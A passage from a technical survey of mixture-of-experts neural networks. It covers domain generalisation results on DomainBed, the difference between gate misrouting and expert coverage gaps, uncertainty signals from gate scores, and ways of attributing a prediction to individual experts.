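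The paper tested the theorem on artificial data in which either a single pixel or a whole patch revealed the label. A fully connected network suits the pixel clue and a convolutional network the patch clue. One network failed completely when one clue became misleading, and the second network failed when the other clue did. The paper numbers its two test sets inconsistently, but on the reading that fits its figure captions, each network had learned the clue that suited it.

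### Experts as branches of a rule

Li and colleagues think of recognition as a set of if-then statements, such as "if the patch shows a tusk, apply a shape filter". In a mixture, the gate can choose the branch and an expert can carry it out. Their second theorem gives the alignment value for a rule with M branches and a mixture of N experts, one of which runs at a time:

alignment value = (N + 1) · max(examples the hardest expert task needs, examples the gate needs)

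The factor is N + 1 because there are N experts and one gate. If N is at least M, every branch can have its own expert. Otherwise, some experts must cover several branches, preferably similar ones.

Suppose a rule has four branches. An expert needs 100 examples to learn one branch, 300 to learn two and 1,000 to learn all four. The gate needs fewer than 100. The alignment value is 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 with one expert, 3 × 300 = 900 with two and 5 × 100 = 500 with four. With eight experts it rises again, to 9 × 100 = 900.

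The formula alone does not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that a mixture suits such rules better than a single network. If one expert could learn all four branches from 200 examples, its value would be 400, which is better than the 500 for four experts. The mixture's advantage depends on how much harder the branches are to learn together than separately, which has to be measured.

Their model, GMoE, starts from a small pretrained vision transformer, ViT-S/16. In two of its later layers, six experts replace the feed-forward part, and the gate picks two of them for each image patch. Every expert begins as a copy of the part it replaces. The gate scores each expert by the cosine similarity between the patch's projected vector and the expert's learned vector, so the length of the patch's vector does not affect the score. Li and colleagues worried that an ordinary linear gate would group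 patches by style, sending a clip-art elephant to the experts that handle other clip art rather than those that handle elephants.

### Results on DomainBed

The table shows accuracy in per cent on held-out domains. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and OfficeHome shows 65 kinds of object as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. TerraIncognita has photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. DomainNet covers 345 classes in six domains, from photographs to quick doodles. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, and SWAD is a training method that averages a network's weights over part of training.

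| Model | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| ResNet-50 with SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.2 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 65.5 |
| GMoE | 88.1 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 67.9 |

The comparison with ViT-S/16 is the fairest because both models start from the same pretrained weights and use similar computation (4.8 billion operations per image for GMoE and 4.6 billion for ViT-S/16). However, GMoE has about 56% more parameters (33.8 million against 21.7 million). More than half of its total gain over ViT-S/16 comes from TerraIncognita, where ViT-S/16 did unusually badly and GMoE still trailed ResNet-50 with SWAD. On the other four collections, the gain averages 1.5 points.

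GMoE's lead over ResNet-50 on DomainNet comes partly from longer training. GMoE trained for 15,000 steps and the plain ResNet-50 for 5,000. After 5,000 steps, GMoE scored 44.6%, which put it 3.4 points ahead instead of 7.5. SWAD also helps transformers. It raised the plain ViT-S/16 to an average of 67.4%, almost level with GMoE without SWAD, and raised GMoE to 68.5%, so the experts' advantage shrank to about one point.

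The type of gate made a modest difference. With a linear gate in the same two layers, GMoE averaged 67.1%, so the cosine gate accounts for about a third of the gain over the plain transformer. The position of the experts mattered far more. When Li and colleagues put experts in every second layer, the average fell to 61.1%, well below the transformer with no experts. They say this is because attributes such as ears and tusks emerge only in later layers. Another possible reason is that six untrained gates disturb a pretrained network more than two do.

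Li and colleagues chose six experts because the data sets are small and each expert trains on only a fraction of the patches. They did not test other numbers. *HMOE* (2022), which describes another mixture for unseen domains, leaves open how to choose the number. *Dynamic Mixture of Experts* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice. Its gate sends each patch or token to every expert whose score passes that expert's threshold. Training adds an expert when some inputs reach none, and removes experts that receive no inputs. In a later comparison over four DomainBed collections, reported in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026), the automated version averaged 62.3%, below GMoE's 64.2%.

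### Do the training features cover the new domain?

The first theorem also assumes that the features found in the test domain occur in training. For every feature vector s that the first module can produce, there must be a constant C such that

p_test(s) / p_train(s) ≤ C

If C is 10, a mistake that affects 1% of training inputs can affect at most 10% of test inputs. If some feature occurs in the test domain but never in training, no finite C exists, so the theorem does not apply. The pangolin's scales would be such a feature for a model trained without examples of scaly animals. Checking the assumption requires data from the test domain.

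Li and colleagues consider it realistic, because even a doodle of an elephant has big ears and a long nose. But a person can recognise a trunk in a single curved line, while the network may not, and the results on DomainNet's doodles suggest that it often does not. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained GMoE with doodles held out, it classified 16.9% of them correctly, compared with 68.8% of photographs when those were held out. Most of the doodles are recognisable with the right training, since a GMoE that Li and colleagues trained only on doodles classified 66.8% of other doodles correctly.

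Adding experts did little to close this gap. After training on paintings alone, GMoE recognised 5.3% of doodles and the plain transformer 5.0%. GMoE's lead averaged half a percentage point over the five unseen domains. Li and colleagues report an out-of-domain improvement of 42.3% over ResNet-50 in this experiment, but that figure averages relative gains, so GMoE's 5.3% on doodles against ResNet-50's 2.2% counts as a 141% improvement.

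A gate also has to send familiar parts to the same experts when the style changes. To check this, Li and colleagues restyled the bird photographs of CUB in three artistic styles and recorded which expert the gate ranked first for each patch. In their examples, the same expert usually processed the same part of a bird in the original photographs and all three artistic styles. One expert processed the wings, beak and tail, another the legs, and two the background. The argument for experts requires this consistency. However, each photograph appears in every style, so a model may have trained on another version of the test image.

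Stable routing matters only if the experts do different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared the outputs of GMoE's experts on OfficeHome and found an average cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means two outputs point in the same direction. The experts start as identical copies and seem to have stayed similar, in which case it makes little difference which one processes a wing.

### Invariances that only some domains share

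Many methods for unseen domains train a network to represent each class the same way in every training domain. Nguyen and colleagues object that this can discard useful features. Coat colour helps to identify animals in photographs and paintings but not in pencil sketches, so a network trained to represent animals the same way in all three may learn to ignore it.

They write the usual aim as maximising

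I(Z; Y) − λ · Σ I(Z; D | Y, D ∈ {i, j}), summed over all pairs of domains i and j

Here Z is the network's representation, Y is the class and D is the domain. I(Z; Y) measures how much information Z contains about the class. Each penalty measures how much information Z contains about which of two domains an image came from, once the class is known. Adding a domain only adds penalties, so the best achievable value cannot rise.

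To show what is lost, they construct four domains. In two of them, feature X₁ equals the label and X₂ is noise, and in the other two the roles are reversed. They argue that one invariant representation must suppress at least one of the features, whereas separate experts can keep both. The example is less convincing than it looks, because the gate can pick the right expert only if the input reveals which pair of domains it came from. In that case, a single network can also pick the right feature and represent the label itself, which is the same in every domain.

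The practical objection to invariance has better support. On one PACS test, a small weight on invariance raised accuracy from 89.2% to 91.7%. A weight a thousand times larger made the training domains almost indistinguishable and cut accuracy to 16.1%.

Nguyen and colleagues' own model, MESSI, has six experts after the transformer's last layer and a soft gate that receives a summary of the whole image. For each class, training aligns an expert's outputs between two domains with a weight of

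a = σ(4ρᵢ) · σ(4ρⱼ)

where ρᵢ is the expert's average gate weight for that class in domain i, and σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose an expert has an average weight of 0.9 for horses in photographs and paintings, and 0 for sketched horses. The alignment weight is then 0.95 between photographs and paintings and 0.49 between photographs and sketches. Even two domains in which the expert is never used get a weight of 0.25, so the restriction to subsets is a soft one. Further penalties push the gate to favour one expert per image, spread the images over the experts and keep the experts' outputs different.

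| Model | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| GMoE, retrained | 87.3 | 73.5 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 64.2 |
| MESSI | 90.9 | 76.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 66.2 |

MESSI leads GMoE by 2.0 points here, or by 1.3 points when compared with the GMoE results that Li and colleagues published. The plain transformer's results match their published figures, including the error margins, so the transformer was probably not retrained under the new conditions.

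Control experiments on PACS separate the effect of the experts from that of the alignment. MESSI's mixture of experts scored 89.1% when trained only to classify. Aligning every pair of domains lowered this to 87.1%, and aligning random pairs lowered it to 87.0%. Letting the gate choose the pairs, without the penalties that encourage confident and balanced gating, gave 89.0%, and the complete method reached 90.9%. MESSI beats the plain transformer by 4.7 points, of which 2.9 come from the mixture or its training conditions and at most 1.8 from the new objective.

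Nguyen and colleagues also examined the gate by comparing the models' alignment weights for every expert, class and pair of domains. MESSI's weights had a correlation of −0.20 with those of the control that aligned everything, while the two controls' weights had a correlation of 1.00 with each other. They conclude that MESSI learns a different structure of shared features.

Expert collapse would produce the same numbers. If a model sends every image to the same one of its six experts, that expert's alignment weights are high and the other five experts' are low. The weights of two such models then correlate at 1 if both use the expert with the same number, and at exactly −1/5 otherwise. The correlations were 1.00 and −0.20 on all four collections. The load on the experts also suggests collapse. On PACS, the standard deviation of their shares was 0.36, where an even load would give 0 and sending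 everything to one expert would give 0.37. Nguyen and colleagues describe their charts of the gate's choices as sharper and more class-structured than GMoE's, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. This doesn't affect the gain in accuracy, but the diagnostics are poor evidence that the gain comes from experts serving different subsets of domains.

Two further experiments tested larger numbers of domains. In one, models classified rotated and coloured digits, with a fixed number of training images spread over 3 to 17 domains. CORAL, which aligns all domains, peaked at 72.0% accuracy and fell to 69.4% with 17 domains, while MESSI peaked at 75.3% and fell to 73.5%. The best possible score is about 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The comparison included no ordinary mixture, so it doesn't show how much of MESSI's advantage comes from using experts and how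 much from selective alignment.

The other test used pictures from 243 automatic wildlife cameras. At new camera locations, MESSI scored 33.2 and GMoE 26.7 on macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally. MESSI also led at familiar locations, 51.1 to 47.3, so part of its advantage is unrelated to new domains.

### One expert per class

Image damage such as noise or blur also changes how a class looks. Kotyan and Vargas (2023), in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions using Mixture of Class Specific Experts*, trained one expert for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Each expert outputs its confidence that an image belongs to its own class, and the model predicts the class with the highest confidence. Every expert runs on every image, with no learned gate, so the design tests specialisation without routing.

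Average accuracy across 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity rose from 44.4% for a standard network to 46.3%. Nearly all of this gain came from four kinds of noise. Accuracy under Gaussian noise, for example, rose from 17.6% to 26.4%. Gains and losses almost cancelled out across the other 15 corruptions. Accuracy fell from 52.1% to 41.9% when the contrast changed, and from 74.4% to 67.6% under simulated frost. On uncorrupted images it fell from 95.2% to 94.1%.

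Training a standard network on deliberately misleading images helped more, raising average accuracy on corrupted images to 50.6%, but it lowered accuracy on undamaged images by 12 points. Adding class-specific experts raised the corrupted-image average by another 1.8 points. Kotyan and Vargas did not test an ensemble of ordinary networks, so this gain may come from combining several networks rather than from giving each its own class.

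### Equal computation and equal pretraining

Mixtures that outperform ordinary networks often have more parameters, use more computation or have a different training history. Videau, Leite and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Experts for Image Classification*, controlled for much of this. They pretrained ordinary networks and mixtures on the same large labelled collection, then trained them further on ImageNet. They tested three sizes of a convolutional network, keeping computation per image equal. Adding experts changed accuracy from 82.9% to 83.5%, from 84.6% to 84.9% and, at the largest size, from 85.8% to 85.7%. A larger vision transformer scored 85.2% with or without experts, even though the version with experts used 50% more computation.

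More complex gates did not clearly beat a linear one, which suggests that the cosine gate's small advantage on DomainBed may be specific to new domains. The number of experts mattered little. A small transformer scored 79.9% without experts, and 79.8%, 80.5% and 80.2% with four, eight and sixteen. These accuracies are for ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about sketches or infrared images. Rokah and colleagues found similarly close results on CIFAR-10.

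*MoEMB* (2026) reports a test of GMoE's method of making experts by copying part of a pretrained network, in this case a 2-billion-parameter encoder for images, video and documents. When one copy ran per token, which kept computation the same, the mixture was no better than the original encoder. It did better only when two copies ran. GMoE also runs two copies per patch, but in only two layers, so it adds little computation.

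MESSI does not meet the condition of equal training time, because it takes about six times as long to train as GMoE. A version that trains faster, but still takes about twice as long as GMoE, averaged 64.3%, practically the same as GMoE's 64.2%.

The comparison between GMoE and the plain ViT-S/16 is still the closest to an equal one on DomainBed. It shows an advantage for experts of 2.5 points with ordinary training and about one point when both models use SWAD. It is less clear whether larger models keep this advantage, because Li and colleagues reported an average of 69.7% for a larger GMoE but no result for a plain transformer of that size.

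## When the gate sends an unfamiliar input to the wrong expert

Suppose a mixture trained on ordinary photographs misidentifies a tiger in an infrared one. The failure is misrouting if another expert would have named the animal correctly, and a coverage gap if none of the experts can recognise a tiger in infrared. In both cases, the expert that ran might give its wrong answer a probability of 0.4 or of 0.99. A mistake at 0.99 is also a confident error, which does more harm because it gives the user no reason to check.

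A better gate corrects misrouting. If no expert covers the input, the model needs a new expert or a way to decline to answer. When the model is confidently wrong, a reliable warning may be enough.

Researchers can run the other experts on the same labelled inputs to tell misrouting from a coverage gap. A language model such as Beam has too many possible sets of experts for researchers to try them all, so failing to find a better set does not prove a coverage gap.

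### Transitive expert error

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) begins its account of confident errors with human specialists. A transitive expert error occurs when someone's real expertise misleads them about a problem that resembles those in their field but works differently. For example, before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts trained in physics priced derivatives with models built for physical systems. Unlike particles, market prices respond to what traders believe about them.

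Mars extends the idea to gates. A gate might misroute the question "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" to an expert on computer networks because of the words "net" and "load", even if the surrounding text is about something else. A question about why an online marketplace becomes more valuable as it gains users might expose a coverage gap, if the model has experts on computer networks and graph theory but none on economics. Mars predicts that the selected expert will then produce fluent, technical and confident text that misstates the causes, and that such errors cluster at the borders between subjects.

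These claims about mixtures of experts are conceptual. Mars presents no new experiments and describes the examples as theoretical illustrations. Mars cites other researchers' measurements, but these mostly concern people or neural networks in general. One is a 20-year study of political and economic forecasters, whose predictions were barely better than chance. None of this shows that a gate's wrong choice causes confident errors in a working model.

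Mars is right that a softmax gate has to select something. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0, even if the low scores mean that the input matches no expert.

Other parts of the argument are doubtful. The examples assume that each expert specialises in a subject, such as computer science, but the experts behind a gate may not. In a large model, choosing the wrong expert in one layer would also be more likely to add an unhelpful vector to the hidden state than to produce a complete answer from the wrong field. Mars also argues that load balancing hides uncertainty by pushing gates towards one-sided weights, but load balancing evens out the experts' total load over a batch and does not require one-sided weights for any single token.

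### Gate confidence on scrambled text

Researchers can measure whether gate weights reveal an unfamiliar input. Wang and colleagues took 16 sequences of web text and either shuffled their tokens or reversed their order. They measured confidence by averaging each token's highest softmax weight over the sequence. Confidence was lower for the altered sequences than for the originals.

The proposed explanation for the more even weights on scrambled text is that training fits the gate's coefficients to the main directions in which hidden states vary. The hidden states of scrambled text lie less along those directions, so the experts' scores, and therefore their weights, differ less. Measurements on reversed text confirmed the weaker match.

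Scrambled text is an easy case, because almost every token follows one it would never follow in normal writing. A well-formed question about an unfamiliar branch of law has ordinary grammar and mostly ordinary words. Its hidden states may be close to those of familiar text, in which case a linear gate will give it similar scores. The experiment also compared averages, but a practical warning has to distinguish between individual inputs. Evenly spread weights are ambiguous, since they can mean that no expert suits the input or that several suit it equally well.

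### Random scores as a warning

Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, tested a warning on properly written questions. They added a small network to some of the gates in a trained language model. For each token, this network replaces the fixed scores with a probability distribution over scores:

score of expert i = trained gate's score + learned correction + random noise

The network also predicts how large the noise should be for each expert and how it is correlated across experts. The model draws several sets of scores, applies softmax to each set, averages the weights and runs the k experts with the highest averages. The experts themselves contain no randomness.

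Training rewards correct answers and penalises departures from the trained gate's score with a noise variance of 1. If the noise is independent across experts, the penalty for an expert with correction c and variance v is

½ · (v + c² − 1 − ln v)

The penalty is zero when the correction c is 0 and the variance v is 1. If the variance falls to 0.1, the penalty rises to 0.70, so the network should predict precise scores only where precision helps the model to answer. The warning signal is the sum of the variances over all the experts. Suppose two tokens have the same average weights, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, but the variances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for one and 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 for the other. Their warning signals are 0.4 and 2.7, a difference that the weights alone would not show.

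The usual alternative is the entropy of the gate weights, −Σ gᵢ·ln gᵢ, which is zero when one expert has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal. For these two tokens it is 0.83.

Li and Wicker trained a 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Granite on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday science. They then tested whether the signals could pick out questions from other collections. Two collections of school science questions were near shifts from OpenBookQA, and medical and legal questions were far shifts. The table shows how often, in per cent, a random question from the other collection gets a stronger warning than a random OpenBookQA question. Chance is 50%.

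| Warning signal | ARC-Easy (near) | ARC-Challenge (near) | Medicine (far) | Law (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary gate | 61.2 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Variance, gate with random parts switched off | 61.0 | 67.7 | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Variance, learned noise | 60.9 | 70.9 | 84.4 | 83.4 |
| Entropy, learned temperature | 62.1 | 69.3 | 83.4 | 82.4 |

Learned variance is much better than plain entropy on the far shifts but no better on the nearest one. Just switching off random parts of the gate on repeated runs achieves more than half of the average improvement. Li and Wicker credit their method's success to the correlations between experts, but a sum of variances leaves them out. Modelling the correlations may still have helped the network learn better variances.

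The last row of the table shows a design that needs less computation. The scores stay fixed, and a small network predicts a temperature that divides them. A temperature of 2 turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the top weight from 0.665 to 0.506. The model then draws its experts at random according to the new weights. The temperature was useless as a warning, at about 51%, but the entropy of the adjusted weights worked almost as well as the learned variance.

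Random scores also reduced overconfidence. Granite's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 25.2 to 1.5 percentage points, while accuracy slipped from 74.6% to 74.0%. Li and Wicker measured this on OpenBookQA itself, so the result only shows that overconfidence fell on familiar questions. The method does little to reduce misrouting, because the model still selects experts by scores centred near the trained gate's. It did make the selection steadier when Li and Wicker added a small amount of noise to the inputs of another model, Qwen-MoE. The experts chosen with and without noise overlapped by 61%, compared with 53% for the ordinary gate.

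### Borrowing choices from similar cases

Misrouting has a more direct remedy when labelled examples are available. *Routing by Analogy* (Lyu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) presents kNN-MoE, which stores hidden states with expert scores that worked well for them and keeps all the model's own parameters fixed.

To build the memory, they run the model on reference questions and their correct answers. At every layer, they record each token's hidden state and the gate's scores for it. They then adjust the scores slightly, in all layers at once, to make the correct next token more probable, and store the adjusted scores with the hidden state.

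When a new token arrives, each layer looks up the most similar stored hidden state. A similarity λ between 0 and 1 decides how much the stored scores count:

final scores = (1 − λ) · trained gate's scores + λ · stored scores

Suppose the trained gate gives three experts scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the stored scores are 0, 1 and 3. With a λ of 0.8, the final scores are 0.4, 1.0 and 2.4, so the third expert ranks first. With a λ of 0.1, they are 1.8, 1.0 and 0.3, which are close to the trained gate's scores, and the first expert ranks first.

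Lyu and colleagues tested three language models on six collections of questions on science, medicine, programming and general knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent, pooled over all the questions. In the last two rows, the same reference questions served as ordinary training data.

| Method | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 26.8 | 43.3 | 52.9 |
| kNN-MoE | 27.5 | 43.9 | 53.7 |
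| Further training of the gates only | 25.4 | 40.1 | 52.3 |
| Further training with adapters throughout | 27.3 | 43.9 | 56.4 |

The gains from kNN-MoE are small, between 0.6 and 0.7 points, but statistically significant for all three models. Since the experts did not change, the gains also show that some of the original errors involved misrouting. Retraining the gates on the same questions lowered accuracy every time, perhaps because retraining changes the gate's choices everywhere, whereas kNN-MoE's memory has little effect on inputs far from its stored cases.

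The benefit was usually largest on text the model predicted poorly. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, OLMoE gained 6.3 points on the third of questions with the highest perplexity and 1.4 points on the middle third, but lost 1.1 points on the lowest third. This fits the idea that trained gates select experts least well on unfamiliar text.

It is less clear how much adjusting the scores contributes. Lyu and colleagues move the scores by one small step, and taking ten steps instead changed accuracy on a medical test by only 0.03 points. The stored scores probably stay close to the gate's original ones, so part of the gain may come from copying the choice made for a similar token. Running the method with a memory of unadjusted scores would test this.

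kNN-MoE cannot fill a coverage gap, and it corrects misrouting only near its stored cases. If an input resembles none of them, the fallback is the same gate that may be at fault. Lyu and colleagues accept that the method depends on labelled examples similar to the test data, so the inputs it helps with are new to the gate but not to the people who run the model. The memory also has a cost. With 1,000 reference questions, the plain version took 14% longer per question and used 80% more graphics memory. A compressed version cut these increases to about 4% and 9%, with slightly lower accuracy.

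### Making a wrong choice less costly

Training can also prepare the experts for inputs that reach them by mistake. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) aims to improve whichever experts do worst, so that the model depends less on the gate choosing correctly. "Distributionally robust" training minimises the loss on the worst group of examples instead of the average loss. Here, each group is the set of tokens sent to one expert.

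At each step, the method works out how much of the model's loss to attribute to each expert:

attributed loss = average over all tokens of (gate weight × size of the expert's output × loss on the token)

Tokens that the gate does not send to the expert count as zero. The method smooths this figure over time and uses it to update an emphasis for each expert, which multiplies the expert's attributed loss during training:

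new emphasis = softmax(old emphasis + η · smoothed attributed loss)

The gate still selects experts in the usual way, and the number of experts per token does not change.

To simulate misrouting, Teng and colleagues replaced each token's selected experts with ones from the middle of the gate's ranking. The loss of an ordinarily trained model rose from 3.187 to 7.249, and that of the robust model from 3.182 to 7.071. The robust model's loss rose 4.3% less, but both models were close to useless, with perplexity rising from about 24 to 1,410 in the ordinary model and 1,180 in the robust one. The test is harsher than most real misrouting, which would more likely substitute an expert just below the cut-off.

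On text from six families of benchmarks absent from training, the robust method left the average loss practically unchanged, at 3.157 compared with 3.151 for the ordinary model, but narrowed the gap between the best and worst experts by 7%. On seven standard tests, it raised the average score of a model with 10.3 billion parameters from 66.3% to 67.7%.

The formulas give reason to doubt that the gains come from training weak experts more. Suppose one expert processes 10% of the tokens with a loss of 3, and another processes 2% with a loss of 6. If their gate weights and output sizes are equal, their attributed losses are in the ratio 0.30 to 0.12, so the better expert gets more emphasis because it processes more tokens. The emphasis also hardly varies at the settings used. If two experts' attributed losses differ by 1, their emphases differ by about 0.1% when η is 0.001, the best setting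 for the smaller model, and by about 1% when η is 0.01, the best for the larger one. Unless the losses differ greatly, the gains may come mainly from giving tokens with large expert outputs more influence on training.

Robust training reduces the effects of misrouting but does not improve the gate's choice of expert. Improving the existing experts on the training data also cannot prepare them for a subject missing from that data.

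### Running more experts when the weights are spread out

If the gate's weights reflect uncertainty, the model can run more experts when uncertainty is high. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule, CARE, for language models whose experts are 16 low-rank adapters.

CARE adds experts in descending order of gate weight until their combined weight reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it selects one expert if the weights are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and three if they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the selected experts' outputs differ strongly, CARE adds up to two more. To compare CARE at equal computation with a gate that always selects four experts, the researchers set the threshold on separate data so that the model runs an average of four per token.

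They report 53.7% accuracy for CARE and 52.8% for the fixed number on ordinary test questions. On harder or more ambiguous questions from the same subjects, accuracy was 53.1% and 50.3%. CARE's advantage grew from 0.9 to 2.8 points on these shifted inputs, which is consistent with extra experts helping most with unfamiliar material.

The study's reported gain on shifted inputs is weak evidence until someone reproduces it. In the main tables, one baseline, DoRA, beats another, LoRA, by exactly 0.6 points in all 24 comparisons, across two language models and several kinds of task. A third baseline, AdaLoRA, beats LoRA by exactly 0.3 points every time. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such constant differences.

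Saliencro and colleagues attribute the gain to shifted inputs flattening the gate weights, so that CARE runs more experts. With an unchanged threshold, the average number of experts would then rise above four, and the computation would no longer be equal as claimed. Keeping the average at four would require a new threshold for the shifted inputs, and in practice nobody may know that the inputs have shifted.

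Even if the figures hold, the rule helps only with misrouting that shows in the weights, and only if a suitable expert ranks near the top. It helps least when the gate puts most of the weight on an unsuitable expert. If that expert has a weight of 0.9, for example, CARE runs it alone, so the disagreement check has no second output to compare.

### Inputs that suit no expert

None of the three remedies closes a coverage gap, because none adds knowledge that the experts lack. The model can only decline to answer or pass the input elsewhere, as Yu and colleagues' image system did by sending inputs to the original CLIP. COSMO's smoothing weakens an irrelevant expert's confident answer, but only if the gate identifies that expert as irrelevant.

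Mars proposes training a separate component, a meta-expert, on examples of coverage gaps so it can tell the system to abstain. Mars also suggests running several experts with similar scores and treating disagreement as a warning. But the same paper argues that voting among experts fails because misleading words can send an input to several experts that share the same mistake. Those experts would agree, so there would be no warning in some of the cases where it is most needed. Disagreement is also hard to interpret inside a transformer, where the experts' vectors are added together and may differ only because each contributes something different.

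A gate that scores each expert separately could in principle show that an input matches none of them well. Beam's gate does this, but the scores are later rescaled, so experts that scored 0.02 can end up with the same weights as experts that scored 0.9. Keeping the original scores as a warning would take almost no extra work, but whether low scores indicate a gap in the experts' coverage would have to be measured.

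Existing tests of warnings do not settle that kind of question. Granite had probably processed plenty of legal and medical text before Li and Wicker trained it on everyday science, so it may well have had suitable experts for their far shifts. Their variance signal shows that a question differs from the latest training set, which does not mean the model has a coverage gap. A stricter experiment would train two copies of a mixture, one with legal text and one without. A signal that detects coverage gaps should be stronger for legal questions in the copy trained without legal text.

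## What it means to say that an expert decided a prediction

Blaming a wrong answer on the gate's choice of expert assumes that the chosen expert had a real effect on the answer. When many experts contribute to one prediction, that effect is hard to establish. A claim that an expert "decided" a prediction combines three questions:

1. Which experts did the model use?
2. Which of them made the difference to the prediction?
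3. Why did the gate choose them?

The gate weights show which experts the model used. There are at least four ways to measure which of those experts determined the prediction, and the results can differ. Explaining why the gate selected those experts means explaining its scores, which the model computes before any expert in that layer runs.

### Four measures of an expert's effect

The easiest measure of an expert's influence is its gate weight, but an expert with a high weight may output almost nothing. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) therefore uses the size of the weighted output, gᵢ·‖Eᵢ(x)‖, where ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. This measures how far the expert moves the hidden state, but not in which direction. A third measure, the direct effect, is the amount that the weighted output adds to the predicted class's score or to its margin over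 the runner-up. Researchers can also remove the expert, run the model again and record how much the score or margin changes.

Suppose a layer has three experts, A, B and C, with gate weights of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20. Top-2 routing keeps A and B and rescales their weights to 0.7 and 0.3. A outputs (1, 0), B outputs (0, 5), and C would output (1, 0). The weighted sum of A's and B's outputs is (0.7, 1.5). The margin is the first number plus a tenth of the second, which is 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85.

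| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Size of weighted output | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Direct effect on the margin | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Fall in margin if removed, leaving a gap | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Fall in margin if removed and C takes its place | 0.12 | −0.15 |

B's output is larger than A's, but it points in a direction that hardly affects the margin. Removing A without replacing it cuts the margin from 0.85 to 0.15. If C replaces A, the weights of B and C become 0.545 and 0.455, and the margin is still about 0.73, because C outputs the same vector as A. Replacing B with C raises the margin to 1.00, even though B's direct effect was positive.

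Removing A without replacing it measures what A contributed in this run, while replacing it with C tests whether the prediction depended on A in particular. The margin also depends on other choices. If C replaces A but the weights keep their original scale, B has a weight of 0.30 and C has 0.25, and the margin is 0.40. If researchers instead replace A's output with its average over many inputs, and A always outputs (1, 0), the margin does not change.

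Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, show that the effect of removing experts depends on what the model computes in their place. They removed the same half of the experts from a language model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and varied only the replacement. The intact model averaged 67.2% accuracy on nine tasks. With the experts removed, accuracy was 61.2% when the model used the next-ranked experts at their original weights, 59.8% when it used each missing expert's average output, and 56.5% when it used the next-ranked experts with rescaled weights.

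The result also depends on the task. With a quarter of the experts replaced by their average outputs, the models in the study kept 92% to 97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions but only 5% to 65% of their score on school mathematics.

### Two classifiers behind one gate

The three questions are easiest to answer when the experts are whole classifiers. Suppose a lender has one classifier for employees and one for self-employed applicants, and refuses a loan if the estimated probability of repayment is below 0.5. For one applicant, the gate gives the self-employed classifier a weight of 0.9 and the employee classifier 0.1. Their estimates are 0.4 and 0.8 respectively, so the model's estimate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the lender refuses the loan.

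The model relied mainly on the self-employed classifier. That classifier also changed the outcome, since the employee classifier alone would have led to approval. If the gate's inputs are items on the application form, the lender can list how much each one added to the gate's scores. Irregular monthly income, for example, may have raised the score for the self-employed classifier.

Even in this simple system, an expert with a large gate weight may make no difference to the decision. If both classifiers had estimated 0.4, the lender would have refused the loan whatever the gate weights were.

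### A token that passes through 384 experts

*What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) studies Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 48 layers of 128 experts, eight of which run in each layer. A token therefore passes through 384 experts in total, and each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. Attention, normalisation and the influence of early experts on later gates prevent a clean division of credit for a prediction among the experts.

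Because of attention, an expert that processed the word "not" near the start of a sentence may affect the prediction at the sentence's end. In a text of 100 tokens, about 37,600 uses of an expert can affect the prediction of the next token, and only 384 of those involve the last token.

Normalisation rescales the final hidden state to a standard size before the model scores the possible next tokens. In the example with A and B, suppose the model divides the sum (0.7, 1.5) by its length, 1.66, which gives a margin of 0.51. Removing A and leaving a gap now lowers the margin by 0.41, to 0.10, while removing B raises it by 0.49, to 1.00. Measured this way, the experts' contributions are 0.41 and −0.49, which do not add up to the margin of 0.51. Herbst and colleagues use a linear approximation of the normalisation, which makes the contributions add up approximately. Such approximations are accurate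 for small changes but may be inaccurate when an expert with a large output is removed.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit between parts that interact. It averages the change an expert makes when it joins each possible group of the others. In the normalised example, A gets 0.71 and B gets −0.19, which add up to 0.51. The shares always add up to the total, but they depend on what "removing" an expert means, and 384 experts form too many groups to test them all.

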